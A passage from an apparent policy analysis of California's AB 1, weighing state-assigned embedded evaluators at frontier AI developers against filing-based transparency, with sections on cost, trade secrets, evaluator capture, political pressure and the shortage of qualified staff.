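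New York also requires developers to register, so its officials can tell whose filing is missing. Registration is of limited use for in-house models, because a registered company could still describe them vaguely. In every state, frameworks and incident reports are the company's own statements, so they do not by themselves let an official see the test records or rerun a test.

Bailey defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument applies well to the baseline standards in the November report, because a list of required tests could be out of date within a year. It applies less well to embedded evaluators, who can change what they look for as models change.

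### Cost, secrecy, capture and staff

Embedded evaluators would cost much more than a filing portal. If a team of ten cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of frontier research and development spending for a company that had just passed AB 1's $100 million threshold, and 0.05% for a company that spent $10 billion. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection for the smallest companies covered, but a weak one for the developers whose in-house models cause the most concern. Those developers may care more about delay. If an assessment took the 20 business days that the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most tests, staff would wait four weeks for each new model.

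Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator with an employee's access could learn how they train their best models. The precautions Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as supervised reading rooms, work best when the company trusts the evaluator. If the state chose the evaluator, a company might restrict access and argue that it was protecting trade secrets. AB 1 would need a quick way to settle such disputes, or the company could delay the evaluation until it had replaced the model.

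Evaluators assigned by the state would feel less pressure to avoid offending a company, since the company could not replace them. State assignment would not prevent a subtler kind of capture, in which evaluators who spend a year in the same office as a company's staff begin to adopt their assumptions. Regular rotation would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

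Evaluators can also come to depend on the government. Staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, were supposed to work independently. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently had officials there report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. California could face the same problem because Cal OES is part of the Governor's office. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies, or to punish one, might press evaluators for a convenient finding. Such pressure would be less effective if evaluators could also report to the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately.

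The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. If California assigned evaluators to every large developer, it would recruit from the same small group as the AI Office, the companies and the verification organisations the state plans to certify.

The Assembly committee's 2025 plan put off compulsory audits until 2030 for this reason. Supporters of AB 1 can answer that the auditing industry will not grow without customers, and that the summer's incidents have made a long wait riskier. California could also begin with the few companies that have the most capable in-house models, and add others as SB 813 produces more certified organisations. But if the first evaluators are hired too quickly, an inexperienced one might approve an easy test, and the company could then cite that approval in its defence.
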